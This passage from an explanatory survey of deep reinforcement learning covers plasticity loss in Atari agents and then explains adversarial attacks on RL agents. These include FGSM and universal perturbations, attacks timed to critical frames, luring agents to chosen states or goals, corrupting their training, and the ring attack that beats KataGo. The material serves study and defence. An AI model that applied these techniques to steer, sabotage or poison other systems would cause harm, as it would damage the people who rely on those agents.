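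The cause lay in the later layers' ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. When a unit outputs zero, training doesn't change the weights leading into it, so a unit that outputs zero for every screen can't recover through ordinary training. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of these units produced anything other than zero.

The remedy the team tried is a small change to the function, called CReLU, which gives each unit two outputs:

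$$\text{CReLU}(x) = \big[\max(0, x),\ \max(0, -x)\big]$$

CReLU turns an input of 3 into (3, 0) and an input of −3 into (0, 3). Unless the input is exactly zero, one of the two outputs is always active and can carry a correction back. Rainbow with CReLU matched or beat its first-visit scores in all five games. Rainbow did about equally well with and without CReLU when it trained on one game without interruption, so a general advantage doesn't explain these scores. A CReLU version with fewer weights than the original also kept its ability to learn, which rules out extra weights as the explanation.

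The damage depends on how the game changes. When Rainbow cycled through ten modes of Breakout, it lost plasticity most clearly in modes that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway it learned faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in all modes but one. Abbas and colleagues averaged only five runs for each result, and they present the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen.

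Even with CReLU, Rainbow forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it every time. In most games, it fell further and further behind an agent that had played the same game throughout.

### Several causes and a choice of remedies

Inactive units explain only part of the loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises later work that found two other mechanisms. The weights can grow too large, and the features can lose rank, meaning that many units come to carry the same information. A network may lose plasticity through any one of these three mechanisms without showing the others.

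The survey also describes primacy bias, in which a network overfits its earliest experience. The replay memory fills gradually, so the agent samples the first steps more often than later ones. In one experiment, too many updates at the start of training hurt an actor-critic agent for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards. An agent can therefore lose plasticity in a single, unchanging game.

Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) calls the cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two causal mechanisms, based on the idea that every reinforcement learning update in effect gives the network a new task. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causes had still not been clearly identified.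 In their own experiments with PPO, the amount of randomness in the agent's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost.

Several methods help networks keep or regain their ability to learn, though there is no agreed theory of why they lose it. Some constrain or perturb the weights during training. Others reset all or part of the network to random values. A full reset restores the ability to learn but erases what the network has learned, so one method keeps several networks and resets them one at a time. Continual backpropagation replaces only the units that contribute least. None of these methods makes a frozen agent better at interpreting a changed screen, which is a separate problem.

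### Training on varied games

The most direct remedy for the frozen agent is to vary the game during training. In the Pong example, suppose the opponent freezes in some training games. The heights b and e then differ, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce errors that increase the training loss. Only weights of 1 and 0 fit both kinds of game, so the loss now favours relying on the ball's height.

Experiments support this, though mostly with methods other than Q-learning. *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Taiga et al., 2023) trained IMPALA on several modes and difficulty settings of the same Atari game and tested it on ones it hadn't seen. Given the same total amount of training data, agents trained on more variants generalised better, but they needed larger networks to do well as the number of variants grew.

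Training on a variety of games can also help. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a large image network on 10 million steps from 50 Atari games. Learning general skills, such as identifying objects and tracking their movement, improved the network's performance in new environments.

Varied training stops an agent from relying on the cues that were varied, but not on others. An agent that has seen frozen opponents in training may still fail when the paddle changes colour. Blüml and colleagues point out that agents have learned the wrong goal even in benchmarks that generate new levels automatically. *JAXtari* makes it easy to vary colours, rules and movements together, but Delfosse and colleagues haven't yet tested whether agents trained that way keep their scores when they face changes they didn't see in training.

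The order of training probably also matters. IMPALA benefited from training on many modes of a game together, while Rainbow lost plasticity when it was trained on the modes of Breakout one after another in blocks of 20 million frames. Its replay memory held only the latest million frames, so soon after each switch it contained nothing from the previous mode.

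## Invisible pixel changes that make a Pong agent miss the ball

A red paddle in Breakout and the missing monkeys in Kangaroo are easy to notice, but changes far too small to see can also ruin an agent's play if somebody designs them for its network. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) describe their experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* as the first to attack trained reinforcement learning agents this way during play. In one example, a DQN agent playing Pong chooses a good move from the original screen. After a tiny change to the brightness of the pixels, it chooses a different move, misses the ball and loses the point. The two screens would be identical if saved as ordinary 8-bit images, which store 256 levels of brightness.

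### Four games and three algorithms

The team trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders using DQN, the actor-critic method A3C, and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how much each update can change them. All the agents used the network design from the 2013 DQN paper.

For each game and algorithm, the team trained five networks from different random starting weights. They attacked at most three of the networks that scored at least 80 per cent of the maximum at the end of training. A3C produced only one such network for Seaquest. Each published score is an average over ten games.

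The attacker could alter the network's input, but not the game or the network. Every brightness value in the input lies between 0 and 1, and the perturbation budget ε limits how much each value can change. With ε = 0.001, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 must stay between 0.499 and 0.501.

### Why tiny changes add up

The attacks use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, developed for image classifiers. They began with the simplest case, an output that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If an attacker adds η_i to each input x_i, the output changes by

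$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\eta_i, \qquad -\epsilon \le \eta_i \le \epsilon$$

Each term is largest when η_i has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight. The most effective change is therefore η_i = ε · sign(w_i), and it raises the output by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where m is the average size of a weight. To lower the output by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

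The budget ε applies to each input value separately, so the total effect grows with the number of values. DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values. If the average weight magnitude is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, each value shifts the output by only 0.00001, but together they shift it by about 0.28.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and each input goes up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.0017. The designed change produces a shift √n = 168 times as large.

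A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given input it behaves almost like one. The gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each input changes, then takes the place of the weights. For a classifier with loss J and correct label y, this gives the FGSM formula:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM holds the weights θ fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels x, whereas training computes it with respect to θ. The method is fast because it needs only one such calculation per image.

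For a linear classifier, the formula gives the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they applied this change with ε = 0.25. Simple, shallow models can therefore have this weakness too.

### Getting a gradient from Q-values

Because a game has no correct label for each screen, Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action instead, assuming that a well-trained agent usually chooses well. The attack is designed to make that action less likely.

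This works directly for A3C and TRPO, whose networks output a probability for each action. DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action a probability of 1 and the rest 0. A very small change to one pixel almost never alters which action has the highest Q-value, so the probabilities stay the same and the gradient is zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow.

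Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

For two actions with Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49. These change smoothly with the Q-values, so every pixel that affects the Q-values now has a usable slope. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the Q-values, and the attack amounts to shrinking that gap. The softmax is only for constructing the attack, and during play the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

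### How the shift compares with the gap

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) measured an average gap of 0.04 between the values of the best two actions for a Double DQN agent playing Seaquest. The shift of 0.28 is seven times that gap.

That comparison is only a rough guide. The weight of 0.01 is invented, and the gap is an average from another team's network. The example also shifts a single output, whereas a real perturbation affects all the Q-values. If they all rise by 0.28, their order stays the same and the agent plays as before. The attacker has to exploit the difference between the two actions' weights. To close a gap of 0.04 with ε = 0.001, that difference must average at least 0.04/28.224, or about 0.0014, per input. This is one-seventh of the weight in the example, so the attack can succeed even when the two actions' Q-values respond to the screen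 in very similar ways.

Real networks are also not fully linear. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, and it moves from one piece to another whenever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that original images and their FGSM versions usually lie on different pieces. It also found that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, and concluded that this contradicts the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The sum ε · m · n is therefore not a reliable prediction for a deep network. FGSM can still work, because it only needs a direction in which the preferred action's value keeps falling relative to the others, even if not at a constant rate.

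Finally, closing an average gap may do no harm, because at many decisions the choice of action hardly matters. In the Pong rally from the 2015 DQN paper, the action values moved far apart only just before the ball arrived. An attack on every frame might keep the paddle in the wrong place while the gaps are small. When the right move later has a much higher value, the paddle may be too far away to reach the ball. This is conjecture, because Huang and colleagues report scores, not the gaps at each decision.

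### What the attacks did to the scores

In many cases, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. DQN, A3C and TRPO were vulnerable in all four games, but DQN was more susceptible than the other two, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that concentrates the same total change on a few pixels. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 input values, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of those values from black to white. For the same ε, this version reduced the agents' performance the most. In Pong, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one, which a person could see but would not be fooled by.

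An attacker could do more harm than these scores show. FGSM makes the preferred action less likely at each decision, without accounting for later effects. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proves that this is not always the most harmful strategy, and some later attacks are planned over many decisions.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

The attacks described so far are white-box, meaning they use the target network's weights. Huang and colleagues also built perturbations on one network and used them against another. This could have failed because each agent collects its own training data, so two agents could learn to rely on different features of the screen.

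The perturbations often worked even on networks they weren't designed for. They did the most damage to the network they were designed for, less to another trained with the same algorithm, and least to one trained with a different algorithm. Even with a different algorithm, they lowered scores significantly in most games, particularly when larger pixel changes were allowed. The attacker still needed access to the game to train a substitute agent.

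The linear example suggests how this transfer can happen. Suppose the attacker knows a substitute's weights but not the target's, all the weights have the same size, and their signs match at 60 per cent of the inputs. The matching inputs push the output the way the attacker wants and the other 40 per cent push it back, so the attack keeps 20 per cent of its effect. The output shifts by about 0.056 instead of 0.28, which is still more than the gap of 0.04 in Seaquest.

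Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for classifiers. They argued that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in one direction misleads many of them. When a deep network and a nearly linear one both misclassified an altered image, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a third type of network, which responds only to inputs near the examples it has learned. The linear explanation therefore seems to account for much of the transfer but not all.

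Attacks that changed only a few pixels transferred especially well. In most cases, they were nearly as damaging to agents trained with a different algorithm as attacks designed for those agents. This is probably because any network that has learned to follow the ball can mistake a fake ball for the real one, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Why DQN might be the weakest of the three

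Nobody has established why DQN suffered more than A3C and TRPO. One possible reason is the small gaps between its Q-values. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, widened these gaps by changing DQN's update rule to lower the values of inferior actions:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y - \alpha\,\big[\max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here y is the ordinary Bellman target and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The preferred action keeps its usual target, while the others get lower ones. On a recorded game of Space Invaders, the new rule produced much larger gaps than DQN's. An agent trained with it also scored significantly better than DQN in 37 of 60 games and worse in one. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to protect the agent from its own estimation errors and did not test attacks. Comparing the two agents under FGSM would directly test whether small gaps explain DQN's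 weakness.

How the agents choose actions may also matter. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the right action from 0.51 to 0.49. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities, as A3C and TRPO agents can, will take the right action 49% of the time instead of 51%. An agent that always takes the most probable action will switch from the right action to a wrong one every time.

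DQN's training objective may also make it vulnerable. It minimises the average error over recorded screens, which don't include screens altered by an attacker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, observe that the right action is usually the same before and after an attack, so an agent with perfect Q-values would rarely be fooled. They argue that resisting attacks requires a small worst-case error, which a small average error doesn't guarantee. But they make a similar criticism of policy-based methods such as PPO, so this doesn't explain why DQN did worse than A3C and TRPO.

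*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) suggests that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too "jerky". In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, Double DQN was more vulnerable than Q-learning with smooth, bell-shaped functions. This may be true of deep networks in general, but it can't explain why Huang and colleagues' three algorithms differed in vulnerability, because all three used the same network design.

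The experimental setup may also explain part of the difference. The A3C and TRPO agents each trained for 200 million steps, while the paper gives DQN's training only as two days. There were also at most three networks per game and algorithm, so a few unusually fragile ones could have affected the comparison.

### From invisible changes to usable ones

A perturbation of ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding to whole levels removes it. This makes it hard to use outside the laboratory, because an attacker would have to get inside the agent's software and alter the pixel values after the software has converted the image. An attacker with that much access might find simpler ways to do harm.

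Rounding the pixel values does not erase the version of the attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts. Huang and colleagues suggest that someone could confuse a self-driving car by putting paint on a road, but they tested only games.

Time is another obstacle for the attacker, because FGSM needs the complete input and a new calculation for every frame. DQN's input contains four frames, and the agent may have stored the first three before the attacker has computed anything.

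### One pattern for every frame

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoided recalculating the perturbation for each frame by using universal perturbations, fixed patterns that an attacker prepares once and adds to every frame. The linear case suggests why one pattern can be enough, because the best change, ε · sign(w), depends only on the weights and is the same for every screen. A deep network's gradient varies from screen to screen, but the gradients may still share a direction.

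For each agent, the researchers recorded one game and selected the decisions where the choice of action mattered most. They then searched for a pattern that would change the agent's choice at 95 per cent of these decisions. Some patterns change each of the four pictures differently. Others make the same change to all four, so the attacker can alter each picture as it arrives. The researchers also adapted an older method that averages gradients over several screens and, in its original form, has to pause every game to compute a new pattern.

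The table gives DQN's average scores over ten games at ε = 0.01, and the computing times for Pong.

| Attack | Pong | Freeway | Preparation before play | Computing time during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34 | – | – |
| FGSM | −21 | 0 | None | 1.3 ms per decision |
| Averaged gradients, new pattern each game | −20 | 2 | None | 5.3 s per game |
| Averaged gradients, one fixed pattern | −21 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per decision |
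| Universal, different for each picture | −21 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms per decision |
| Universal, same for all pictures | −19.8 | 4 | 138 s | 0.027 ms per decision |

A score of −21 is the worst possible result in Pong, so the fixed patterns did almost as much damage as FGSM. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop in score. With the weights from the linear example and ε = 0.01, random noise would typically shift an output by 0.017, while a designed pattern would shift it by 2.8.

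These perturbations also survive 8-bit encoding more easily, because a budget of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels. The universal attack with a different pattern for each picture cut scores by more than half once ε reached 0.004, or about one level, in all nine combinations of three games and three algorithms. At ε = 0.01, every attack ruined every agent except PPO in Freeway, including the other agents trained with PPO and those trained with the actor-critic method A2C. DQN's extra weakness therefore matters most at very small budgets.

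Tekgul and Marchal classify FGSM as too slow for real-time use because it takes longer than the 0.4 milliseconds the Pong agent takes to respond. They also say it takes longer than the time between decisions, but they report that time as 67 milliseconds. FGSM would be fast enough if an attacker could delay each frame by a little over a millisecond. The stronger argument for a fixed pattern is that the attacker doesn't have to see the whole input before applying it.

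The attacker in this study needs the agent's weights and a way to alter its input. The researchers left black-box attacks for later work.

### Recent tests of undefended agents

Undefended agents remain vulnerable. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2021 to 2025 and lists serious performance losses under attack among the field's main security problems. But a 2026 benchmark shows that the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

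*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested agents on two tasks whose inputs are short lists of numbers instead of images. LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, has 8 inputs, and the driving task Highway has 25. Besides FGSM, the study used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each, and JSMA, which alters only the most influential inputs. The table shows each agent's average score over budgets from 0 to 0.05, as a share of its score without an attack. SAC is an actor-critic method.

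| Agent and task | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| SAC, LunarLander | 97% | 59% | 80% |
| DQN, Highway | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Averaged over all budgets, DQN lost at most about a fifth of its score, far less than in the Atari experiments. The loss at the largest budget was probably greater. If the score fell linearly as the budget grew, an average of 79 per cent would mean a loss of about 41 per cent at ε = 0.05.

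The effect may be milder partly because the inputs are short. With an average weight of 0.01, a change of 0.05 to each of 8 inputs shifts an output by only 0.004. But networks with few inputs may have larger weights, and the tasks differ from Atari in other ways, so the benchmark can't separate the causes.

DQN was also not always the weakest agent. It lost more than SAC under FGSM but less under PGD. The comparison is imperfect because SAC played a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, and the attacks on SAC had a different limit on how much they could change the input.

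Keeping a high percentage of its score doesn't always mean that an agent copes well with attacks. A PPO agent kept 100 per cent of its score on Highway in every test, even with defences that cut SAC's score to less than a fifth. The PPO agent may have driven in much the same way whatever its input, so an attack could change little.

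## Attacks that use timing, lure the agent or corrupt its training

An agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly. In Pong, one wrong movement as the ball arrives loses the point, but a hundred wrong movements may have no effect while the ball is at the other end of the screen. An attacker can therefore alter frames only at the decisions that matter, or cause a series of errors that leads the agent to a chosen place. In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues instead altered every frame and treated each one separately.

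### Striking when a mistake costs most

An episode of 100 decisions offers 2¹⁰⁰ ways of choosing which frames to alter, far too many to try. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut in the agent's own preferences. For DQN, they turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and subtracted the lowest from the highest:

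$$c(s) = \max_a p(a \mid s) - \min_a p(a \mid s)$$

The attack altered a frame only when c reached a chosen threshold. If two actions are both worth 0.7, for example, c is 0. If the value of one drops to −0.9, the probabilities of choosing them become 0.83 and 0.17, and c, the difference between the two, rises to 0.66. DQN's predictions changed in much this way as the ball approached in the Pong rally from the 2015 paper.

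At the selected moments, the attack pushed the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, changing each brightness value by less than 0.007 (just under two levels in an 8-bit image). In one game of Pong, altering step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score. Altering step 84 made the agent move down instead of up, and it missed the ball.

Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games, though not in Pong.

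An attacker can thus use a Q-network's own Q-values to find the moments when a wrong action would reduce the agent's return the most. The Q-values are a good guide only where they are accurate. If the network gives two actions the same value when one of them is disastrous, an attacker who relies on c will miss a good time to attack.

The moments when a wrong action does the most damage are also harder to exploit, because the attack has to close a wider gap between action values. In the linear approximation, closing a gap of 1.6 with a budget of 0.007 requires an average weight difference of about 0.0081 per input. That is nearly six times the difference required to close the average gap in Seaquest with a budget of 0.001. The real networks were evidently sensitive enough that this mattered little.

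### Luring the agent to a chosen state

In their second attack, Lin and colleagues tried to bring the agent to a target screen. They trained a model on recorded video to predict future screens from a sequence of actions, and used a planning program to search for a sequence that would end close to the target screen. The attack altered the current frame so that the agent took the first action in that sequence, then planned again from the resulting screen.

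The team found targets the agent could reach by playing random actions from a saved position and using the final screen as the target. In three of the five games, the lure succeeded in more than 70 per cent of trials when the target was less than 40 decisions away, which is under three seconds at DQN's usual fifteen decisions a second. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted screens less accurately.

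An attack counted as successful if the final screen closely resembled the target, whether or not the agent was worse off there. The experiment therefore measured how well the attacker could steer the agent, not how much harm this did. The targets were also probably easier to reach than a distant one chosen for its danger, because random actions tend to leave a player near the starting point.

### Making the agent pursue another goal

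An attacker may want the agent to keep working, but for a different purpose. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that delivers its goods to the attacker's property. The paper's experiment used Pong agents that had learned to win. The attack gave them a new goal of hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line as often as possible, even if the opponent returned the ball.

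The researchers put a second network in front of the agent's Q-network to add a small change to every input. They treated the two networks as a single Q-network and trained it by ordinary deep Q-learning on the new reward, but updated only the front network's weights.

The researchers attacked eight DQN agents, each playing for 40,000 frames. Without the attack, the agents hit the middle about 100 times while trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as DQN agents trained from scratch to do so. The researchers judged that the changes, though visible, would not have bothered a human player. Spread evenly, the changes would have come to about four brightness levels per pixel.

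Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a separate DQN trained for the new goal picked an action and FGSM pushed the victim towards it. The five agents the team had trained took the chosen action 86 to 95 per cent of the time, so the method worked about as well as the trained front network. For three agents from OpenAI, the rate was 49 to 61 per cent. Those agents had trained for 200 million frames instead of 80 million and had taken fewer random actions late in training, either of which might explain their resistance.

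In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) made DQN follow the decisions of Rainbow, a stronger Q-learning agent. They prepared one fixed pattern for each action. At every decision, they checked which action Rainbow would take and added that action's pattern to the screen. More than 95 per cent of DQN's actions then matched Rainbow's, and its scores in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid rose to Rainbow's level.

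The attack improved the victim's score, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate any harm. But each pattern forces an action whatever the attacker's goal, so the same patterns could be used to impose a worse policy.

The team also computed a new change for every frame and tested this on an untrained DQN with random weights. With large enough changes, up to 90 per cent of its actions matched Rainbow's. It reached Rainbow's score in Space Invaders when the changes averaged about 5 brightness levels out of 255, and in HERO when they averaged about 10. Since an untrained network can be this easy to steer, the weakness can't be due to Q-learning alone.

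Both teams needed the victim's weights to prepare their attacks. Hussenot and colleagues left attacks on an unknown network for later work.

### Finding the strongest attack by reinforcement learning

Forcing the agent to take the action with the lowest Q-value is not always the most harmful attack. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff with a tool in its hand. Its network gives a value of 10 to staying on the path, 9 to stepping to the edge and 6 to dropping the tool. This attack makes the agent drop the tool, which lowers its expected return by 4 points. But the value of 9 for stepping to the edge is accurate only if the agent then steps straight back. If the attacker makes the agent step to the edge and alters the next frame too, the agent walks off the cliff, which is worse than dropping the tool.

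The victim's Q-values estimate the return if it acts well from then on, which it won't do under a continuing attack. The attacker needs values that account for the continuing attack, and Russo and Proutiere (2019) show in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* that finding them is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's state is the true state of the game, its action is the altered input s̄ that it shows to the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Since the agent's policy π is fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment.

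Let W(s) be the discounted reward that the agent can still expect under the strongest attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

$$W(s) = \min_{\bar{s}\,:\,d(s,\bar{s}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, W(s') \mid s,\ a = \pi(\bar{s}) \,\right]$$

Here d(s, s̄) measures how far the altered input is from the true one. The minimum over permitted inputs replaces Q-learning's maximum over actions.

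The attacker can solve this equation by trial and error, without the agent's weights. In Pong, Russo and Proutiere described each screen by four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Their attacker, itself a DQN, could shift one of these objects by one pixel at each decision. After the attacker had trained for 500 games, the agent's score had fallen from the maximum to near the minimum.

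The learned attacks also did more damage than gradient-based ones in four simple control tasks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the agent scored −103 on average without an attack and −135 under a gradient-based one. A learned attack lowered the average to −163, or −174 when the attacker also used the agent's policy to guide its exploration. The worst runs scored −200.

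Russo and Proutiere prove a limit on the damage as well. Let α be the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state, R the largest possible reward and V_max the largest value the agent has in any state. The loss in value is then at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\big(R + \gamma V_{\max}\big)$$

V_max can be as large as R/(1 − γ), which makes the limit 2αR/(1 − γ)², so it grows with the square of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000αR, but no agent can lose more than 200R, so the guarantee is useful only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by less than 1 per cent. DQN's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a successful attack shifts them by 100 per cent.

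In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to make successive perturbations work together. They argue that earlier learned attackers responded to the current screen without accounting for their earlier perturbations. Their network, AAT, also receives the preceding screens, actions and perturbations. It learns from recorded attacks, including poor ones, by estimating how much more harm each perturbation did than is usual in that state.

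The table gives DQN's average score in Breakout over ten runs. In the last column, the attackers had no access to DQN and prepared their attacks on a substitute agent.

| Attack | With DQN's weights | With a substitute agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 |
| FGSM on every frame | 34 | 118 |
| Timed attack | 58 | 68 |
| PA-AD (learned) | 46 | 98 |
| TSGE (learned) | 6.4 | 44 |
| AAT (learned) | 6.6 | 28 |

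Random play scores 1.7 in this game, so the best attacks reduced the agent to nearly random performance. AAT was no better than the older TSGE when the attacker had DQN's weights, but it lost less of its effectiveness against an unknown network. It also reduced A3C, TRPO and PPO agents to between 6 and 8 points when the attacker had their weights, so the vulnerability was not specific to Q-learning.

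When both attacks had access to the agent's weights, the timed attack did less harm than FGSM applied to every frame, which contrasts with the results of Lin et al. He et al. attribute this to the difficulty of locating the critical frames and setting the threshold. PA-AD also did less harm than FGSM, although a perfectly trained attacker with the same budget would do at least as much, since it could copy FGSM. The harm done by a learned attack is therefore only a lower bound on the harm possible, and a better-trained attacker might do more.

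Attackers can also learn to interfere with an agent's actions instead of its input. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) gave two attackers the same amount of training against an agent playing Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. One learned to remove legal actions, and the other learned to replace the agent's chosen action with a different legal one. The agent's average result fell from −0.02 to −1.01 with removal and to −0.24 with replacement. The paper attributes the difference to removal taking away the agent's ability to choose. But an attacker free to replace every action could force the same play, so part of the difference may come from how well each attacker learned or how often it could intervene.

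### Interfering with an agent while it learns

The agents in these attacks had all finished training. An attacker who can alter the screens an agent sees during training may be able to influence what it learns, even without changing its score or its weights. The Bellman target depends on the next screen, so if an altered screen makes the network overrate a bad action, the target for the previous action is wrong too, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier actions. The altered screens also go into the replay memory, so the agent may train on them many times.

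In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested an attack on a DQN's training in a custom version of Pong. They first trained a separate DQN to lose by reversing the sign of the score. While the target agent was learning to win, they altered its screens to steer it towards the losing agent's actions. They had no access to the target's weights, so they used a substitute network that trained alongside it. The target's results soon fell below those of an undisturbed agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

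The substitute was useful because most perturbations transferred. When the researchers trained two networks on the same replay memory, more than 70 per cent of the perturbations made for one also affected the other. However, the target was not a strong player, reaching a winning rate of only 51 per cent after undisturbed training of the usual length.

The results may also have fallen either because the agent learned to lose, or because it learned reasonably well but played badly while its screens were still under attack. Telling these apart requires stopping the attack and testing the agent on clean screens. Behzadan and Munir did this in a second study, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), although the attacker there only tried to prevent the right action and had no goal of its own.

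In that study, DQN agents learned Breakout and Pong undisturbed until they were close to their best scores. The attacker, who now had their weights, then began to alter some of the screens by up to 0.004, or about one brightness level. The outcome depended on how many:

| Share of screens attacked | Scores as training continued | Later play on clean screens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | Fell, then recovered | Almost as good as before |
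| 80% or 100% | Fell and did not recover | Much worse |

Heavy interference had therefore damaged what the agents had learned as well as what they saw. Under lighter interference, the scores fell steadily before they started to rise. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay memory contains enough altered screens for the network to learn from them. The agents that recovered also coped better with later attacks than agents that had never been attacked. Training against attacks as a defence relies on this effect.

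The researchers tested nothing between 40 and 80 per cent, so we can't tell from these tests where the threshold lies. Agents that explored by taking occasional random actions lost less of their score at the low point, while those that explored by adding noise to their weights recovered sooner. An attacker with a definite goal, like the one in the first study, might be harder to recover from than one who only causes errors.

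### Beating a Go program with legal moves

In a two-player game, an attacker doesn't have to alter the other player's input. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by placing stones and passing like any other player.

KataGo learns from games against itself, but it does not use Q-learning. One part of its neural network proposes moves, another estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to examine possible continuations. The first part is trained to match the moves that the search preferred and the second to predict who won, so neither uses a Bellman target. Because KataGo has the look-ahead that DQN lacks, it is a good test of whether search protects an agent from being misled.

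The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first version won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early and losing on points. When the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

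They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and often its prediction changes only one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to amateurs, and its method is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

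The next table shows how often the ring attack succeeded. Search is measured in visits to positions in the search tree per move. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the last four rows show attackers retrained to beat the updated networks. The figures for 2023 and 2024 networks come from Wang and colleagues and from a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

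| KataGo network | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

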